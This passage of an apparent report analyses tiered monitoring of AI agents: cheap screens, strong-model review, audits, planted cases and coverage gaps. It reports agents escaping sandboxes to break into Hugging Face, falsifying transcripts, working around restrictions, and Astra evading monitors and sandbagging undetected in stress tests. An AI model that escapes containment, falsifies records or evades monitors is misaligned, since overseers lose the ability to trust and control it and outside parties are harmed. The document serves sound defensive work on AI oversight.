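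The trial also tested a milder form of tiering than most AI monitoring uses. A screen for an AI system has to clear nearly everything without human help, but here a radiologist read every scan, including the 30,464 with the lowest scores, and the AI system decided only which scans got a second reading. Skipping the low-risk scans would have saved about three-quarters of the first readings and missed six of the 244 detected cancers, but the trial provides no direct evidence about that trade-off.

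MASAI was the only randomized trial of AI-supported mammography to have reported results when AuntMinnie covered its final findings in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*. The trial took place in one region of Sweden, with one AI system and mostly very experienced radiologists.

### How many cases to send

A company should send people fewer cases than they could get through by hurrying. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who tires, using 125 deliberately difficult agent actions. The reviewer's reliability follows this formula:

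reliability = the larger of 0.2 and 1 − 0.02 × (cases reviewed beyond capacity)

A reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches every dangerous action in the first 25 cases, but the catch rate falls to 60% by the 45th case and stays at 20% from the 65th on. Sending this reviewer every action let 57% of the dangerous ones through. Sending only the riskiest 64% of actions let 42% of the dangerous ones through, even though some of them then ran without review. With a capacity of 50, the best share to send was 72%.

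Turan stresses that this follows from the assumed fatigue curve and is not a finding about people. Real reviewers also make mistakes when fresh, and some can handle heavy workloads. Most of the radiologists in MASAI read more than 5,000 scans a year. The method is useful because a company that measured how its own reviewers' catch rate changes over a shift could find the point at which another case does more harm than good. If too many cases still reach the reviewers, the company can add a machine stage or raise the threshold for escalation.

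A tiered system can also give people fewer, larger decisions. A user who approves a plan makes one decision about the whole task, when it is easy to say what the agent must not touch. A plan can't cover every command that follows, so each one still needs an automatic check.

### What to show the reviewer

A person can't make a good decision about a command without knowing what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports about agents and files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let actions run without approval, and in 31, the approval request didn't contain enough information. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains.

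A better request would state which files the command will change, who owns them and whether the change can be undone. Claude Code already collects some similar facts for its automatic check, such as whether a command would discard unsaved work, and these would be just as useful to a person.

It is harder to decide whether to show reviewers the screen's risk score. The score can direct their attention, but it can also lead them to agree with the machine. As a compromise, the MASAI trial showed radiologists the score from the start but instructed them to read the scan before turning on the AI system's marks. The radiologists did not always follow the system. It labeled about 1% of scans as extra high risk, and radiologists were told to call those women back unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They called back 39% of them.

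The answer may also depend on the purpose of the review. In an escalated case, the reviewer can use the reason for the escalation to decide where to look. In a random audit, the reviewer is looking for what the screen missed, and could be more likely to miss it too if they know the screen found nothing. It would be safer to mix audited cases with escalated ones and hide the scores until the reviewer reaches a first verdict. This is an inference from the prevalence effect, and MASAI did not test it.

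### Whether to plant test cases

Planted cases make harmful cases seem more common, which can keep reviewers alert. Most other remedies have failed. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including slowing people down and having them work in pairs. Only giving people bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and this also increased false alarms.

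In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) scattered the planted targets through the task instead. Students searched 250 displays, a tenth of which contained the target, a letter T. They found more of these real targets when the researchers mixed in another 50 displays with known targets, and false alarms stayed rare. Students seem to have improved because they believed targets were more common, not because of the feedback they got.

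But when students searched for both Ts and Os and every planted target was a T, they got better at finding Ts and no better at finding Os. This may be because planted targets drew people's eyes to similar shapes without making them look at more of the display, as eye tracking in a later experiment showed. Planting cases of stolen passwords in a queue of agent transcripts may therefore not help a reviewer spot falsified test results. The planted cases need to cover every kind of harm that matters, including those that have never occurred.

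*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case. But a second reader doubles the human work, while planted cases can add much less. If a reviewer reads 200 escalated cases a week and two are harmful, adding 20 planted harmful cases raises the harmful share from 1% to 10%, for 10% more work.

Planted cases would be useful for measuring the reviewer's recall even if they did nothing for alertness. After ten weeks, the company in this example would have 200 results, enough to estimate recall on the planted cases to within about seven percentage points. Evans and colleagues suggested auditing radiologists this way, and none of the radiologists in their study reported recognizing a planted scan. Planted commands also need a safeguard, which Anthropic used in its study, so that nothing dangerous runs if the reviewer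 approves one.

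## What does a cheap screen miss, and when is it better to review everything in depth?

A cheap screen tends to miss harm that doesn't resemble its training examples and harm that shows only across several steps. The reviewer never sees the cases the screen lets through, so the whole system's recall can't exceed the screen's. Reviewing everything in depth is better when one miss could do enough harm to justify a great many reviews, or when nobody knows how common harm is, provided the review can wait until after the action. OpenAI reviews everything in depth for its own coding agents and, since September 2026, for all tool use by its GPT-6 Astra model. But even a thorough reviewer can judge only what is in the record, and Astra's written reasoning contains less of the evidence a reviewer needs than that of earlier models.

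### The screen's recall is a ceiling

Once the reviewer is good, improving the screen does more to catch harmful actions than improving the reviewer further. In the million-action example, a perfect reviewer would increase the number caught from 86 to only 90. With the original reviewer, raising the screen's recall from 90% to 99% would increase it to 94.

When agents repeat the same kind of harm, one screen with 90% recall can be far more dangerous than another. Suppose ten agents each take ten harmful actions, and each agent does a different kind of harm. If a screen misses a random tenth of harmful actions, a given agent has a one in ten billion chance of getting all ten past it. A screen that always catches nine of the kinds of harm and never catches the tenth also has 90% recall, but one agent gets all ten actions past it. Developers should therefore measure recall separately for each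 kind of harm.

Misses also produce no alerts, so they can continue unnoticed for a long time. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that it had failed for eleven months to notice a gap in its classifiers for known types of chemical and biological weapon. Training the screen on the reviewer's verdicts does little to close such gaps, because the reviewer judges only the cases that the screen escalates.

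Lowering the screen's threshold helps only if its scores are related to the harm in question. If a screen escalates 2% of actions and its scores are unrelated to some kind of harm, it catches 2% of that harm. To catch 90%, it would have to escalate 90% of actions.

### Where the misses come from

A classifier scores every input, even one unlike anything in its training data. It can give an attack a confidently low score, as happened when activation probes missed nearly every attack in very long prompts. Escalating uncertain cases doesn't catch these attacks, because their scores fall outside the uncertain range. A company could add a check that escalates anything unfamiliar, but that check would also escalate many harmless new uses.

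Harm can also build up over many steps that each look innocent. OpenAI tests Astra on difficult conversations about self-harm and violence, in which typically no single message reveals what the user intends, but the whole conversation can. OpenAI has a safeguard that combines signals from several conversations.

A screen that scores each step separately can miss harm that only becomes clear over many steps. Suppose one project in 10,000 is harmful, and an agent takes a step that is twice as likely in a harmful project as in a harmless one. The probability of harm rises to about one in 5,000, which is usually too low to justify escalation. After ten such steps it is 9%, and after 20 it is 99%. A screen that adds up the evidence would escalate the project by about the tenth step, while one that scores each step separately never would. Real steps are related to each other, so the evidence would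 build up more slowly.

Even a reviewer who reads a whole transcript can miss harm that is spread across many transcripts. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) deals separately with "diffuse sandbagging", in which a model deliberately underperforms across many tasks. Each transcript might contain only slightly mediocre work, so a reviewer would have to compare many to notice a pattern.

The screen and the strong monitor may also miss the same harmful actions. This makes full review and audits less useful, though it does not lower the cascade's recall, as the million-action example showed. If the five harmful actions that the strong monitor would miss are among the ten that the screen misses, reviewing everything recovers only the other five. An audit that uses the strong monitor also finds at most half of the harmful actions that the screen let through, so it understates the screen's misses by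 at least half.

Shared blind spots are a realistic concern because developers often build monitors from their own models, as monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) point out in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*. They want independent evaluators inside AI companies to test whether the monitors cover all internal use, can detect a rogue agent, and are trustworthy.

People or models that know how a screen works may also avoid it.

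### What a random audit can show

In a random audit, a reviewer examines in depth a random sample of the cases that the screen let through. This is the most direct way to estimate what the screen misses, but it requires very large samples when harm is rare. If a share p of the passed actions is harmful, the probability that n audited actions include no harmful ones is:

probability of finding none = (1 − p)ⁿ

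If an audit of n passed actions finds no harm, the 95% upper bound on the rate of harmful actions is about 3/n. For 3,000 audited actions, that bound is about 1 in 1,000, so 10 million passed actions could still include about 10,000 harmful ones.

The screen's recall could then be almost anything. Suppose the reviewer has confirmed 900 harmful actions among those the screen escalated. If the screen missed none, its recall is 100%. If it missed 10,000, its recall is 8%. To show that recall is at least 90%, the company would have to rule out more than 100 misses, which means auditing about 300,000 actions and finding none harmful. The strong monitor could do this for $6,000 at 2 cents an action. Human reviewers who need five minutes per action would take 25,000 hours.

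An audit that does find harm is also imprecise. If two of the 3,000 actions are harmful, the best estimate for all 10 million is about 6,700 harmful actions, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 800 to 24,000.

These figures assume that the auditor never makes a mistake. If the auditor catches only 70% of the harmful actions in the sample, the upper bound after a clean audit rises from 10,000 to about 14,000. Auditors may do worse, since people often miss rare targets and a model used as the auditor may miss the same kinds of actions as the screen.

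Random audits are also slow to reveal that a screen has stopped working. If one action in 10,000 is harmful and the screen lets everything through, an audit of 3,000 random actions has only a 26% chance of including a harmful one. Sending a few known harmful examples through each product every day would reveal a complete failure much faster. But only an audit of real traffic can find kinds of harm that nobody thought to test for.

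### Auditing more where the stakes are high

A company can make the same number of audits more useful by concentrating them on the actions that could do the most damage. Suppose 100,000 of the 10 million passed actions are high-stakes. A harmful action causes a loss of $10,000 if it is high-stakes and $10 if it isn't. The company can audit 3,000 actions, and it finds no harm in the ones it audits.

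| | Equal chance for every action | More audits of high-stakes actions |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes actions audited | 30 | 2,000 |
| Upper bound on harmful ones | 9,500 | 150 |
| Possible loss from those | $95 million | $1.5 million |
| Other actions audited | 2,970 | 1,000 |
| Upper bound on harmful ones | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Possible loss from those | $0.1 million | $0.3 million |

Moving most of the audits to the high-stakes actions triples the uncertainty about the others, but it cuts the total possible loss from about $95 million to under $2 million. To make this total as small as possible, the company should choose the number of audits in each group in proportion to:

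√(number of actions × loss if one is harmful)

Here that means about three audits of high-stakes actions for every audit of another action. When the company estimates the overall miss rate, it has to weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling. Otherwise the high-stakes actions count for far too much.

The strong monitor could also check all 100,000 high-stakes actions for $2,000. If the company can afford that, it should escalate them all and keep random audits for the rest.

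Signals that take little compute can guide sampling in a similar way. OpenAI uses reasoning models to find past ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood worsened, and then to check whether the model did something wrong. These conversations are about twice as likely to contain problems. OpenAI says another of its methods, LASER, combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to choose which data to examine. Each signal misses some problems. For example, a user who doesn't know that their agent leaked a password has no reason to be upset, so some of the sample should still be completely random.

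### Reviewing every session

The alternative is to have the strong monitor review everything. By March 2026, OpenAI was using its most powerful model, then GPT-5.4 Thinking, to review 99.9% of its internal coding-agent traffic for signs of misalignment, meaning that an agent pursues something other than what its users and developers want. The monitor read whole sessions, including the agent's inputs, actions and reasoning. Serious cases went to people within 30 minutes.

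People received about 1,000 alerts from tens of millions of sessions, or at most one session in 10,000. So this system is still tiered, but its first stage is a strong model instead of a cheap one. The strong model's recall now limits how much the system can catch, and people have far less to read.

The monitor found agents that worked around restrictions to finish a task, but no sabotage or scheming. This is some evidence that sabotage and scheming were rare, though a monitor that couldn't recognize them would also have found none. OpenAI reduced the risk of missing them by running several monitors on each session, including older models that may miss different things.

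OpenAI extended this kind of review to customers when it released Astra on September 3, 2026. *Safety overview* (OpenAI, 2026) states that the company monitors all tool-using work by the deployed model for misalignment, "with significant compute cost". Inside the company, the monitoring system pages people who can stop an agent's work.

OpenAI has since added more stages to its internal system. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes below the model-based reviewer, and an investigative agent and a further automated investigation above it, followed by a human response. OpenAI also audits current internal traffic and tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks. Even a company willing to pay for a strong model to read everything uses both cheaper and more expensive stages.

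### Traffic that no monitor reads

Reviewing everything in depth works only if the review covers every agent. In July 2026, agents running a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their sandboxes and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI concluded that the monitor it deployed afterwards would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) notes that this monitor was not running at the time. OpenAI made its judgment in hindsight about a known incident, but it suggests that wider coverage would have helped more than a more sophisticated monitor.

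Coverage is hard to measure even with inside access. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week study by employees of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The team had access to OpenAI's code and interviewed about a dozen of its staff. METR estimated that 99.2% of internal Codex traffic was eligible for monitoring, according to *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI's Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026). For agents that used OpenAI's strongest models through a general programming interface, the estimate was only 75% to 94%, with substantial uncertainty. These figures describe the system as of July 21, before OpenAI had finished changing it.

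A monitor that skips some traffic misses any harm in it, just as a screen misses harm in the cases it wrongly clears. If harm is spread evenly over the traffic, a monitor with 95% recall catches 71% of the harm when it reads 75% of the traffic, and 89% when it reads 94%. The cheap cascade in the million-action example caught about 86%, because it covered every action. A company with a fixed budget may therefore do better to screen all its traffic cheaply than to review three-quarters of it in depth.

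Anthropic has had monitoring gaps too. Its August report disclosed an instance of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

### Why depth does not guarantee detection

A model's written reasoning often reveals its plans, and OpenAI's monitors rely heavily on this. Astra's written reasoning is shorter than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and often leaves out or weakens the evidence a monitor needs, according to system card passages quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. It is also more often empty or nearly empty. The UK's AI Security Institute confirmed this and found that Astra can solve significantly harder problems without showing its reasoning.

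When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its internal monitors, the model sometimes succeeded on certain sabotage tasks. It could also underperform on tests without being detected. These stress tests show that Astra could sometimes get past the monitors, but they don't show that it tries to in ordinary use. OpenAI reports that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often overall than its predecessor.

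Lower monitorability also makes a fall in flags harder to interpret. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misalignment as GPT-5.6 Sol. If the monitor's recall was the same for both models, Astra misbehaved about half as often. In a hypothetical case where recall was 90% for Sol and 60% for Astra, Astra misbehaved about three-quarters as often. Any drop in recall would make the improvement look larger than it was.

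The loss matters more for some harms than for others. If an agent deletes a customer database, the command is in the record regardless of what the agent wrote beforehand. If an agent deliberately does a poor job, its reasoning may be the only evidence that distinguishes sabotage from an honest mistake. Spending more compute on the review does not recover evidence that was never written down. Activation probes might recover some of it, since they don't depend on what the model writes. That is a reason to keep a low-compute probe even where a strong model reads everything.

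The record itself can also be wrong. METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face incident from about 1,300 transcripts, and Henry quotes their finding that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated. The changes found were all small, but METR couldn't rule out that it had missed more convincing ones. Reviewers need logs that the agents can't edit.

METR also has doubts about Anthropic's monitoring. In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed the company's claim that, as of July, misalignment in its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. Their best guess was that the claim is true, more because of the models' limited abilities than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently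 ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR's review was fairly light, since it relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not test the monitors. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but redacted nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues say they did not change their conclusions. If the risk is low mainly because the models' abilities are limited, weaknesses in monitoring will matter more as the models improve.

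### Choosing between a cascade and full review

Full review is worth its extra cost when it prevents more harm than it costs. Ignoring false alarms for the moment, this happens when the loss from one harmful action is greater than:

extra cost per action / (base rate × difference in recall)

In the million-action example, full review costs 1.95 cents more per action than the cascade and has 9.5 percentage points more recall. The result depends heavily on the base rate:

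| Share of actions that are harmful | Loss per harmful action above which full review is worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about $20 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about $2,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about $200,000 |

If reviews became ten times cheaper, these figures would fall to about a tenth. False alarms raise the figures, because full review produces about 9,800 more of them than the cascade when the two monitors' errors are independent. If each one costs $5 of somebody's time, the middle figure rises from about $2,000 to $7,200. So a company that wants to review everything may gain more from a reviewer with fewer false alarms than from a cheaper one.

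A company that doesn't know its base rate can't use the table confidently. It could first review everything for a month while also running the screen, which would show roughly how common harm is and how much of the harm found by the reviewer the screen would have missed. The company could then switch to a cascade if the results justified it, and repeat the exercise when it deploys a new model, which may misbehave in new ways. Reviewing everything is attractive for the same reason full-width chess programs were in the 1970s, because neither depends on a crude first impression to decide what to examine.

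The cascade saves time when a check has to finish before the agent acts. Suppose an agent takes 200 steps and a deep review takes 20 seconds. Reviewing every step would add 67 minutes to the task. If a screen escalates 5% of the steps, the reviews add just over three minutes.

Reading the whole history each time also multiplies the computation a monitor needs. If a task takes 200 steps and each adds 1,000 tokens to the record, a monitor that rereads the record at every step processes 20.1 million tokens. One that rereads it every 20 steps processes 1.1 million, and one that reads it once at the end processes 200,000. A monitor can avoid much of this rereading by storing its earlier computation. Even so, full review takes the least computation when it happens once, after the work is finished, which is too late to stop an irreversible action.

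### Blocking first and reading everything afterwards

A company can use a cascade to block actions and a strong monitor to read everything later. Anthropic combines internal blocking classifiers with automated monitoring after the fact, and its risk report covers reversible and irreversible threats separately. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes a similar combination of sandboxes, blocking safeguards and monitoring.

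Adding the cascade costs little for a company that already pays for full review. Suppose that in the million-action example, 20 of the 100 harmful actions are irreversible. The cascade blocks about 86 harmful actions before they happen. The strong monitor then checks everything the screen let through and finds 9 or 10 more, about two of them irreversible, but misses the remaining five. The total cost is $20,100, which is $100 more than full review alone, because the strong monitor checks each action once either way.

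The two irreversible actions are the weak point. A company can reduce their number by sending every irreversible action to the reviewer before it runs, whatever its score. For the others, the damage depends on how quickly somebody can stop the agent after the monitor raises an alert. OpenAI can now stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order, but stopping the run in the company's earlier incident took hours.

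Reading everything afterwards also improves the screen, because the strong monitor finds harmful actions that the screen let through. Each one is a new training example for the screen, and reviewing only the escalated cases would never find it.

A company that can't afford to review everything in depth can have the strong monitor review a random tenth of the actions that passed the screen, which in this example costs about $2,000. This will find only about one in ten isolated misses. But if an agent gets 20 harmful actions past the screen, the chance of finding at least one is 86%, assuming the strong monitor catches 95% of such actions it reviews and its errors are independent. If the strong monitor can't detect that kind of harm, the chance is zero no matter how many actions it reviews.
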